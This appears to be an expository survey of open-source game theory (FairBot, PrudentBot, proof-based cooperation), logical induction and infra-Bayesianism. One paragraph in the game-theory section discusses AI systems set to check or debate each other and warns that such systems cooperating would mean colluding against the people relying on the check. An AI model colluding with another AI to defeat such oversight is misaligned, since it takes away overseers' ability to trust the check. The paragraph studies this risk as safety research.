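Barasz and colleagues found no useful sense in which PrudentBot is optimal. For any two modal agents that behave differently, a third exists that cooperates with one and defects against the other, so no agent can do best against every opponent. They think PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents one would expect to meet, but have not proved it. Games with more players, or with several good outcomes, raise bargaining problems that these agents do not solve.

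The field has no formal definition of "robust". Oesterheld told Filan that one game theorist found it strange that nobody had defined robustness as a solution concept, like Nash equilibrium. Researchers have proved that particular changes to the code are harmless, but they have no general account of which changes should be.

### Proof searches with a budget

FairBot as defined above could not run on a computer, because its search never ends when there is no proof to find. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for programs with limited searches, given suitable parameters, and Critch proved the central case.

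The notation □ₖA means "A has a proof of at most k characters". FairBot with budget k checks all proofs up to that length and defects if none shows that the opponent will cooperate. The ordinary proof of Löb's theorem does not account for length, but each of its steps adds characters. For example, if A has a proof of k characters, the theory can also prove □ₖA, but this second proof may be longer. E(k) denotes an upper limit on its length.

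Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about programs with budget k. Suppose the theory proves, for all k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Suppose also that f(k) grows faster than E applied to any fixed multiple of log k. Then the theory proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The logarithm appears because writing down the number k takes only about log k digits. One general proof covers all budgets, and adapting it to a particular k mostly means writing in that number. As budgets grow, the proof of cooperation takes up a shrinking share of them, so two FairBots with large enough budgets find it and cooperate, though the theorem does not specify how large the budgets must be.

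Critch calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate and that proof fits within the program's budget plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. If the allowance grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs with large enough budgets cooperate, even if their budgets and code differ.

Critch and colleagues later collected cases in which intuition fails. One is CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with high limits defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems more cooperative than FairBot because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. The argument is the same one that shows FairBots cooperate with each other, with cooperation and defection swapped. A CUPOD limited to proofs of ten characters cooperates even with DefectBot,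 because no relevant proof is that short.

The theorems suggest that institutions about to become transparent to each other, such as companies that will be able to read each other's bylaws, should adopt FairBot's policy of cooperating once they can confirm that the other side will cooperate. CUPOD's policy of cooperating until they can confirm that the other side will defect may lead to mutual defection as soon as each side understands the other. The theorems prove this for programs, and applying it to institutions is an analogy.

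### Cooperation without proofs

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple fix for the program that simulates its opponent and copies its move. With a small probability ε, the new program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies meet, each new simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the chain ends after 1/ε programs on average. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

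With the payoffs above, an opponent that cooperates with probability q against this program gets 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q on average. If ε is below one half, the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. DefectBot can exploit the program, but only with probability ε, so it averages 1 + 2ε, slightly more than the 1 it would get from FairBot.

Oesterheld argued that simulation also needs less computation, since the time a blind search takes to find a proof grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues replied that the order of the search makes no difference to their theorems. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works when the programmers have anticipated each other's designs. Against unfamiliar opponents, the programs would have to search, and Critch and colleagues acknowledged a trade-off between flexibility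 and speed.

Simulation becomes harder with three players. Each program has to simulate two others, so every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and for small ε the expected number of simulations grows exponentially. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, designed programs that reach a much wider range of equilibria. If the programs share a source of random numbers, a general result like Tennenholtz's holds. They also proved that, without shared randomness, simulation cannot achieve everything that comparing source code can.

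So cooperation did not require provability logic, even when it had to survive harmless changes to the code. Some proof-based programs don't need Löb's theorem either. Oesterheld described to Filan a program that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against an exact copy, the two halves of that sentence are equivalent, so the proof is trivial.

Provability logic lets programs of different designs cooperate without random choices or any risk of exploitation. It can also be used to work out what programs that reason about each other will do. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that proof-based and simulation-based versions of FairBot cooperate with each other.

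A practical objection is that few real programs are simple enough for anyone to prove much about them. Running a large neural network is far easier than proving what it will do. Filan suggests that the proofs stand for well-founded beliefs of any kind, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for those too, but neither he nor Oesterheld claims to know that it does. Armstrong's observation that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning gives reason to doubt it. Critch and colleagues describe a probabilistic FairBot, which cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. Two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. But this program still needs a proof about the probability that its opponent cooperates.

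### Computer-checked results and partial transparency

Researchers outside MIRI now use this theory, though some of them also work on AI safety. This puts it at about level 2 on the scale of uptake. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's equilibrium from Löb's theorem in an appendix, and *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) cites both Barasz and colleagues and Critch. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) evaluates language models in this setting.

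The largest theoretical advance is by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They fixed one proof system and proved their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs with equal budgets, counting each program's match with itself.

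Critch and colleagues listed the outcome of FairBot against CUPOD as an open problem. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CUPOD, and the reverse. This symmetry would imply that the two programs take opposite actions if the actions were also interchangeable inside the proof system, which they might not be. Duclaux and colleagues built a system in which exchanging the actions turns any proof into another proof of the same length. In that system, one program must cooperate while the other defects. FairBot is unexploitable, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

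They also corrected a mistake about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had set its match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise and given mutual cooperation as the answer. In fact DIMCID defects against everyone if its proof-search budget is large enough. If it could prove that it will defect, it could also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because the first half would be false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

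The remaining nine pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, as does PrudentBot's match with its own copy when both of PrudentBot's tests have the same budget k. Each PrudentBot must prove that the other defects against DefectBot, which is true only because a search for a proof fails. Showing that a search of length k fails is at least as hard as showing that the theory has no contradiction of about that length. The theory can prove this for any particular k, but nobody knows whether it can do so in about k characters. If it cannot, two such PrudentBots defect against each other, so the cooperation that Barasz and colleagues proved for unlimited searches may fail for limited ones.

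Duclaux and colleagues have in mind an application where cooperation is dangerous. Some safety methods have one AI system check another's work or argue against it, and if the two systems cooperated, they would be colluding against the people who rely on the check. Because real systems rarely see each other's full code, the researchers also studied programs that get only partial information. They proved that if each player can always change what their program does without changing what the other program observes, the equilibria in which players do not randomise have the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

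## Logical induction and probabilities for unproved statements

FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof and defects when it doesn't. As Levine points out, this is a binary distinction, so it treats an unproved claim that is almost certainly true the same as one that is almost certainly false. Mathematicians make finer judgements, and most have some degree of confidence in the conjectures they work on. Logical uncertainty is this kind of uncertainty, about statements that logic makes true or false but whose truth nobody has computed. Logical induction is meant to deal with it.

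### Why ordinary probability theory gives no guidance

Suppose you know what program a computer is running but are unsure of its output. The input may have depended on a coin toss you didn't see. You then need to look at the coin, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating your beliefs afterwards. Or the program may calculate whether a distant digit of π is even, and you haven't done the calculation. Then there is nothing to observe, and you can reduce your uncertainty just by thinking.

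Probability theory does not allow the uncertainty about π. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Arithmetic fixes every digit of π, so if the 87,653rd digit is a 7, that fact follows from any truth, including 1 + 1 = 2, and you would have to be as sure of the digit as you are of that sum. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the difficulty by 1950, and philosophers call it the problem of logical omniscience. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the rule should apply only once somebody has proved the implication. This permits uncertainty before there is a proof, but it doesn't determine what to believe in the meantime.

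*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no computable function both gives probability 1 to every theorem of Peano Arithmetic and adds up correctly over statements that the theory proves incompatible. Given such a function, a computer could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting each sentence or its negation and choosing one that has positive probability together with everything accepted so far. This would produce a computable, consistent theory that settles every question of arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. The best available is a limit-computable function, for which a program can produce a series of estimates that converges on the right probability, but nothing indicates how close the current estimate is.

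A stronger requirement is that the probability that every number has some property must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers have it. Mercier and colleagues show that a function meeting this requirement would give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. By Tarski's theorem, such a function cannot even be defined in arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They gave up one closely related to this requirement, that confidence in a general statement should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more instances.

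### From a bookmaker to a market

The betting argument for the rules of probability comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A combination of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and people whose probabilities obey the rules are safe from it. But this standard is too strict for logical claims. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the other person doesn't, so only an omniscient person is safe.

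Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker condition, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that any solution would have to involve computational complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues combined these suggestions by limiting what the bookmaker can compute. They turned the single bookmaker into a market with many traders, an arrangement close to a learning algorithm that Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock had published in 2012. The market has four ingredients:

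- Shares: each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
- Prices: on each day n, a program sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. The price is read as the probability of the sentence.
- Deduction: a slow process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano Arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
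- Traders: a trader is a program that produces an order each day. The order is a formula that determines how many shares to buy or sell from the prices so far, including today's. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Before the truth is known, a trader's holdings have one possible value for each way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

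Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem is published on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on every share is certainly worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day for ever and exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is provable. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 in total. Once "A or B" is published, the holdings are worth at least $10 on every remaining labelling.

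### How the algorithm sets prices

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. The proof gives an algorithm, which works in four steps.

1. List the traders. The algorithm goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program fails to produce a valid order in time, it makes no trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere in this list.
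2. Give them budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader whose orders shrink whenever they could bring its total losses above b dollars.
3. Combine them. Trader number k with budget b gets the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and joins on day k. All the weighted copies together form one large trader, which can never lose more than $2. If any single trader could exploit the market, this combined trader could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain.
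4. Find prices at which the combined trader cannot profit.

The last step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point where it is. A list of prices for finitely many sentences is a point in a cube. The map raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping the price between $0 and $1. At a fixed point, the trader leaves each sentence alone, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, none of which can make money. A computer can't always find the exact fixed point, so it searches for fractions close enough that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. These gains total at most $1, so neither the combined trader nor any other trader exploits the market.

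Brouwer's theorem applies only if orders change continuously with prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more will trade at every price. If the trader has to move gradually from buying to selling, then at some price in between the trader does neither.

Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer had used the same device in 2005 under the name defensive forecasting. In their version, a sceptic announces a continuous strategy for betting against a forecaster, who then picks a probability at which the sceptic cannot gain. The review of earlier work in *Logical Induction* does not mention defensive forecasting. *Logical Induction* extends the device to all sentences of a formal language at once, with bets that may take an extremely long time to settle.

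### Pricing distant digits of π

Let the nth sentence be "the digit of π at position A(n) is a 7". Each sentence is easy to write down, but A grows so fast that checking the digit takes far longer than n days. Suppose that about one in ten of these sentences is true and that no efficient method picks out a group with a different proportion.

Suppose that on day n the price of the nth sentence keeps falling to 6 cents or lower. A trader can exploit this by buying a full share at 6 cents, nothing at 8 cents, and a proportional fraction in between. One share in ten pays $1, so a share bought at 6 cents earns 4 cents on average. The trader must also keep its risk bounded, so it never holds more than one share in total on digits that are still unknown. This slows it down enormously, but the criterion sets no deadline for profits. The table shows the result of trading 1,000 shares at various prices,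 once all the digits are known.

| Price | Trade | Value of 1,000 shares at that price | Eventual payout on them | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | Buy | $60 | About $100 | About $40 |
| 9 cents | Buy | $90 | About $100 | About $10 |
| 10 cents | None | $100 | About $100 | None |
| 15 cents | Sell | $150 | About $100 | About $50 |

The trader that stops buying at 8 cents doesn't exploit a price of 9 cents, but the list includes other traders with narrower margins. One of them eventually exploits any gap that keeps recurring, however small, so the price of the nth sentence on day n must converge to 10 cents. Each sentence's price later moves to $1 or $0, when the deductive process reaches that digit.

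The result assumes that the digits look random to every efficient test, including tests that use the market's own prices. If an efficient method for predicting them exists, some trader uses it, and the prices come to reflect that method instead.

### What follows from the criterion

The criterion is stated only in terms of traders and profits, but Garrabrant and colleagues use it to derive formal versions of 10 of the 17 properties on their list. The proofs follow a similar argument. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the framework, gives the intuition that if prices failed to reflect a pattern that an efficient method can identify, a clever trader could use the pattern to exploit the market.

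The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging below 40 cents and above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever. The limiting prices are also coherent. The price of a theorem converges to $1 and that of a refutable sentence to $0, and if two sentences are incompatible, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. The price of a sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1.

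Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve when all that matters is which sentences are provable. A program could price every sentence at $0 and change the price to $1 when a proof appears. The more important theorems are about how soon prices become accurate. If an efficient program generates an endless list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n converges to $1, even if its proof appears much later. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano Arithmetic can't prove that it does so for every input. The market learns to price "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 by day n, long before anybody could run the program on that input. The separate prices for 0, 1 and 2 also come to add up to about $1, even if nothing indicates which output is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved claim after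 checking enough earlier ones.

Calibration means that about 80% of the sentences priced near 80 cents are true. A logical inductor achieves this in the long run if the proportion of true sentences settles down, but it may not. Suppose the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each group is entirely true or entirely false depending on its own unpredictable digit of π. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, but after a very large group turns out true, nearly all the sentences priced at 50 cents so far have been true. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the record comes arbitrarily close to good calibration infinitely often.

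The market also prices sentences about its own prices. Its prices for statements such as "today's price of A is above 70 cents" become accurate, except when the price of A is too close to 70 cents to distinguish. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents, its price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, and ends up so close that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. The 2013 work on probabilistic reflection treated such sentences similarly, but its method was not computable.

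Another theorem concerns a logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs. Roughly, its probability for A today, given that A's price will later exceed 95 cents, is at least 95%. Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies only on proofs from having the corresponding general trust in its own theory. The theorem about logical inductors makes an exception for paradoxical sentences by using a gradual cutoff around 95 cents. It concerns only beliefs and does not establish that an agent would approve a successor's actions.

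There is a similar gap between particular and general statements about consistency. For any computable function f, the price on day n of "Peano Arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of f(n) or fewer symbols" converges to $1. The price of "Peano Arithmetic is consistent" converges to less than $1, because Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

### What the theorems leave out

The algorithm is computable but far too slow to be practical. To set one day's prices, it tries lists of fractions until one works, testing each list against every relevant way of labelling the sentences true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues did not try to make it efficient, and its running time depends on arbitrary choices such as the order of the traders. Traders far down the list also start with tiny stakes, less than 2⁻³⁰⁰ dollars at position 300, so earlier traders with worse methods can outweigh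 them until they have multiplied their money many times.

The theorems also give almost no information about any particular day. The market would still satisfy the criterion if every price on day 23 were changed to zero, because a trader can't make unlimited profits from one bad day. "Timely" means that prices are accurate by day n for all sufficiently large n, and there may be no useful estimate of how large n must be.

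Better engineering cannot remove this limit entirely. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a date after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. You could then test whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price against smaller and smaller margins after the computed dates. If the sentence were a theorem, the search would eventually find a proof. If it were not, its limiting price would be below $1, so the price would eventually be outside the margin after a computed date. Because no program can test every sentence for provability, no program can compute these dates.

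Mercier and colleagues object to limit-computable probabilities in general on similar grounds. Scientists rely on statistical methods that are exact only for infinitely large samples, but they usually know how fast the errors shrink. Mercier and colleagues consider a probability that is computable only in the limit, without a rate of convergence, as useless as one that arithmetic cannot define. The objection applies to the limiting prices of a logical inductor. It has less force against the theorems about the price of the nth sentence on day n, since a computer can calculate that price, but those theorems also give no useful rate of convergence.

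Garrabrant and colleagues defend the algorithm as an ideal, comparable to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Solomonoff's method considers every computable hypothesis and is impossible to run, yet many practical learning methods follow its pattern of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues leave it as an empirical question whether a version of their algorithm with a narrow subject, simple traders and approximate prices would work well.

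Two other gaps matter for anyone who wants to build an agent. The first is that an agent that needs to know about a particular statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), can't direct the algorithm to work on it. The second, more serious gap concerns conditional probabilities, which give the probability of one statement on the assumption that another is true. If the assumption is consistent with the theory, the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with that assumption added. If the theory refutes the assumption, the assumption's price goes to zero. The conditional probability is then a ratio of two prices that both approach zero, and no theorem guarantees that it is sensible.

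To compare its options, an agent that runs a fixed program has to consider what would happen if it took each one. It will take only one of them, and the program already determines which, so the statement that it takes any of the others is false and, in principle, refutable. Once a statement has been refuted, logic alone permits any conclusion from it. For example, a mathematician in 1993 could usefully say what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but since the proof, any conclusion follows from that assumption. Prices might still be reasonable until the statement about the agent is refuted, but Garrabrant and colleagues had no guarantee of this.

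### Theories that came afterwards

Bounded inductive rationality, which Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer presented in 2023, is a theory of choice for reasoners who are not logically omniscient. An agent faces an endless series of decisions, and competing hypotheses each pair a recommended option with a promised reward. The agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose options yield the promised rewards. It learns from options it has taken, so it doesn't need probabilities conditional on actions it will never take. The theory resembles logical induction in requiring that no efficient strategy be neglected for ever, but it has its own criterion and does not need the market algorithm.

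Heuristic arguments, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed in 2022, are better described as an alternative to logical induction, because they address the same uncertainty without relying on the 2016 theorems. The aim is a procedure that makes a best estimate of a quantity from a given set of arguments, presuming that two things are unrelated until an argument connects them. Number theorists reason this way when they estimate how many pairs of primes differ by 2 by treating the primes as randomly scattered. A logical inductor's estimate, by contrast, is a price that comes from the trading records of a vast number of programs, and no argument for the estimate can be recovered from that price.

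The tiling work of Demski and colleagues would depend on logical induction more directly, but so far the link is only a conjecture. There is little evidence that logical induction has been used outside alignment. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) lists the 2016 paper in its references, alongside older work on calibrated forecasting, but the citation does not establish that any result depends on it. Mercier and colleagues, who do not cite the 2016 paper, end with the open question of how to define a computable probability function that learns logically without having to know every theorem from the start. The daily prices of a logical inductor are a candidate answer, though they obey the rules of probability only approximately.

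## Infra-Bayesianism and learning when no hypothesis is true

A logical inductor can do well even if none of its traders has a correct theory of the sentences on the market. But it only makes forecasts, whereas an agent also has to act, and its actions affect what it observes next. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent can learn and act when every complete description of the world that it can consider is false.

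### Agents smaller than their worlds

A Bayesian agent has to compute what each of its hypotheses predicts, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the agent itself. Simulating the world exactly would take more, because the world contains the agent and may contain other, more powerful agents. Diffractor and Vanessa conclude that realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, usually holds only in toy models. Self-reference leads to the same conclusion, because an agent with a perfect prediction of its own next action could read the prediction and do the opposite.

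Two agents that try to learn about each other face the "grain of truth" problem. If Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. One attempted solution gives both agents the same "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that use it. Kosoy objects that the agents' designers would have to agree on an oracle in advance.

Without realizability, a Bayesian agent can become almost certain of one false hypothesis after another. Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads three quarters or one quarter of the time, but the flips actually come in runs of 1 head, 10 tails, 100 heads, 1,000 tails and so on. Each head multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by three, and each tail divides them by three. After the 100 heads the odds are 3⁹¹ to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, and after the 1,000 tails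 they are 3⁹⁰⁹ to 1 against it.

Some guarantees for Bayesian learning hold without realizability if the environment settles into stable long-run frequencies, which these flips never do. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Kosoy said that realistic environments don't either.

Being smaller than the world does not always hinder a learner. Pathak, Kosoy's co-author on a 2026 paper, accepts that a learner cannot simulate a process more complex than itself, but asks when learning requires an exact simulation. A learner can find out that a coin lands heads half the time without simulating the air around it. The problem is more serious when the complicated part of the world does not behave like random noise, for example because it includes an opponent who is studying the learner.

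### Credal sets and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism replaces complete hypotheses with partial ones. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits, and the agent suspects that every second bit is 0. A Bayesian hypothesis would also have to give probabilities for the other bits. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead consider the set of all probability distributions in which every second bit is certain to be 0. If the pattern holds, the true distribution is in this set, even if no program could compute the other bits.

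This is an example of a credal set, a non-empty set of distributions that is closed and convex. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. For a single coin flip, a credal set is an interval of probabilities of heads, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

The agent values a payoff by its worst-case expectation, which is the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it. Averaging over the set would defeat the purpose, because the average is again a single distribution with a definite prediction for every bit. With the interval above, a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 30 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 on tails is worth 55 cents. These values add up to 85 cents, but the two tickets together are worth $1, because one of them always pays. The 15-cent difference corresponds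 to the width of the interval. In ordinary probability theory, the separate values would also add up to $1.

The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility, as if an adversary, which Diffractor and Vanessa call Murphy, picked the distribution from the credal set after seeing the policy. An agent can also hold many partial hypotheses at once by giving each credal set a prior probability and averaging their worst-case expected utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

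### Keeping to a plan after an observation

A Bayesian agent that makes a plan will still agree with it after each observation. An agent with a credal set may not, if it simply applies Bayes' theorem to every distribution in the set. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with an agent that sees a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments and has no probability for which:

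- COPY: the agent gets 1 point for naming the side that the coin shows, and 0 otherwise.
- REVERSE HEADS: if the coin shows tails, the agent gets half a point whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 point for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

If the coin shows tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and loses no points in REVERSE HEADS. If the coin shows heads, a plan to say "heads" is worth 1 point in COPY but only ¼ in REVERSE HEADS, while a plan to say "tails" is worth ½ in COPY and ¾ in REVERSE HEADS. Among plans that don't choose at random, the agent should pick the second, because its worst case is ½ rather than ¼.

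Now suppose the coin shows heads. An agent that forgets about the other branch finds that either answer could earn nothing, so it no longer has a reason to keep to its plan. To avoid this, the agent needs two more numbers for each environment, a scale and an offset. The scale is the probability of the observation in that environment, which is ½ in both. The offset is the part of the plan's expected reward that came from the branch that did not happen, which is ½ in COPY and ¼ in REVERSE HEADS.

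| Method | Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the tails branch | "Heads" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forget the tails branch | "Tails" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep scale and offset | "Heads" | ½ × 1 + ½ = 1 | ½ × 0 + ¼ = ¼ | ¼ |
| Keep scale and offset | "Tails" | ½ × 0 + ½ = ½ | ½ × 1 + ¼ = ¾ | ½ |

With the offsets, the agent still prefers "tails". The offsets depend on the rest of the plan. If the agent had mistakenly planned to say "heads" after tails, the offsets would be 0 in COPY and ¼ in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" would then have the better worst case, ¼ compared with 0 for "tails". Given its mistake, the agent should also have planned to say "heads".

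An affine measure is a probability distribution multiplied by a scale λ, together with an offset b. It gives a payoff f the value λE[f] + b, where E[f] is the expected value of f under the distribution. An infradistribution is a closed convex set of affine measures that meets some technical conditions. It gives f the lowest value that any measure in the set gives. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

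To update an infradistribution, the agent restricts each measure to the outcomes still possible and adds the expected reward from the excluded outcomes to the offset. It then shifts and rescales all the values so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1. In the example, this step subtracts ¼ and doubles the result, but the same answer remains better.

Kosoy told AXRP that there is a more elegant, equivalent definition, in which an infradistribution is a rule that assigns a value to every payoff. A larger payoff never has a lower value, and a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the average of their values. In the coin example, holding half of each ticket is worth 50 cents, while the average value of the two tickets is 42.5 cents.

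### Older theory and Newcomb's problem

Much of this was already known. The philosopher Isaac Levi named credal sets, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them in 1991. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that anyone whose preferences meet certain natural conditions maximises worst-case expected utility over a set of distributions. Kosoy (2023) acknowledges in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that even the update rule is equivalent to one that Gilboa and Schmeidler described in other mathematical language. Kosoy describes the main novelty as the connection to reinforcement learning, with credal sets serving as hypotheses that an agent can learn from experience.

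The theory also applies to agents whose environment predicts them. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes, and the agent may take the first alone or both. The first holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The second always holds $1,000. Causal decision theory, which compares actions by their effects, recommends taking both because their contents are already fixed, but agents who take only the first box get far more money.

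In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent can adopt a hypothesis in which the predictor may predict anything, but a wrong prediction leads to infinite reward. This fits the agent's experience, since it never sees a wrong prediction. Infinite reward is never the worst case, so the worst case for each choice is a correct prediction, which gives $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. The agent maximizes its worst-case reward, so it takes one box.

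Kosoy and Appel later found that the infinite reward, which looks contrived to give the desired answer, needs no special rule. An empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event, gives the same result because the minimum over an empty set is infinite by the usual convention.

The method still fails if a prediction is never tested. Suppose the first box is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. In the worst case, the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves the first one empty, so the agent never sees it full and the prediction is never tested. If the predictor sometimes filled the box at random, every prediction would have some chance of being tested, and the method would work again.

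### Robust bandits and their regret

In an ordinary bandit problem, each option, or "arm", has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. Regret is how much less total reward the learner expects to get than it would by always choosing the best arm. With K arms and T rounds, the best learners have regret of about √(KT), and no learner can achieve slower growth in general. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

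In a robust bandit problem, each hypothesis gives every arm a credal set over outcomes. The learner knows the list of hypotheses but not which one is true. In each round it picks an arm, and an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's true credal set. The learner then sees an outcome drawn from the distribution and collects the reward. Let V be the highest worst-case expected reward of any arm under the true hypothesis. The regret over T rounds is

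R(T) = T × V − E[total reward in T rounds].

Suppose one arm pays $1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and another pays $1 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9. The first arm has the better worst case, so V is 40 cents per round and the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is $400. A learner with expected earnings of $380 has a regret of $20.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, the master's thesis behind the 2025 journal article, Kosoy (2024) studied hypotheses made of linear equations that relate the arm to the average outcome without fully determining it. An equation might fix the sum of two measurements, for example, but neither measurement separately. For a large class of these problems, Kosoy gave an algorithm whose regret grows as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Regret grows at the same rate for ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case of these problems.

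Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to a much wider range of decisions. A learner can accept low rewards while it gathers information that distinguishes the hypotheses, but not for long afterwards. Appel and Kosoy defined a quantity that measures this trade-off for any class of hypotheses and determines whether some learner can keep regret below T raised to some power less than 1. Their measure of distance between hypotheses is asymmetric, because a vague hypothesis can account for anything a more precise one predicts, but not the reverse. Their method for estimating the environment imitates a prediction market, as logical induction does.

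One application is reinforcement learning in T separate episodes of H steps each, with S possible states and A actions. Appel and Kosoy proved a regret bound of order H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithms. The previous bound grew as T^(2/3) rather than √T. They did not show that their algorithm could run in a reasonable time.

The agent plans for the worst case only among the possibilities a hypothesis allows. This partly answers the objection that worst-case planning is too cautious when most of the world is not trying to harm the agent. A hypothesis that the agent is doomed whatever it does has no effect on its choices, because all policies do equally badly under it. Appel and Kosoy also reply formally that several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and that a learner with low regret for every hypothesis earns about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. Suppose the second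 arm above in fact always pays with probability 0.9. If the list includes the hypothesis that this arm pays with probability at least 0.8, a low-regret learner must end up earning about 80 cents or more per round.

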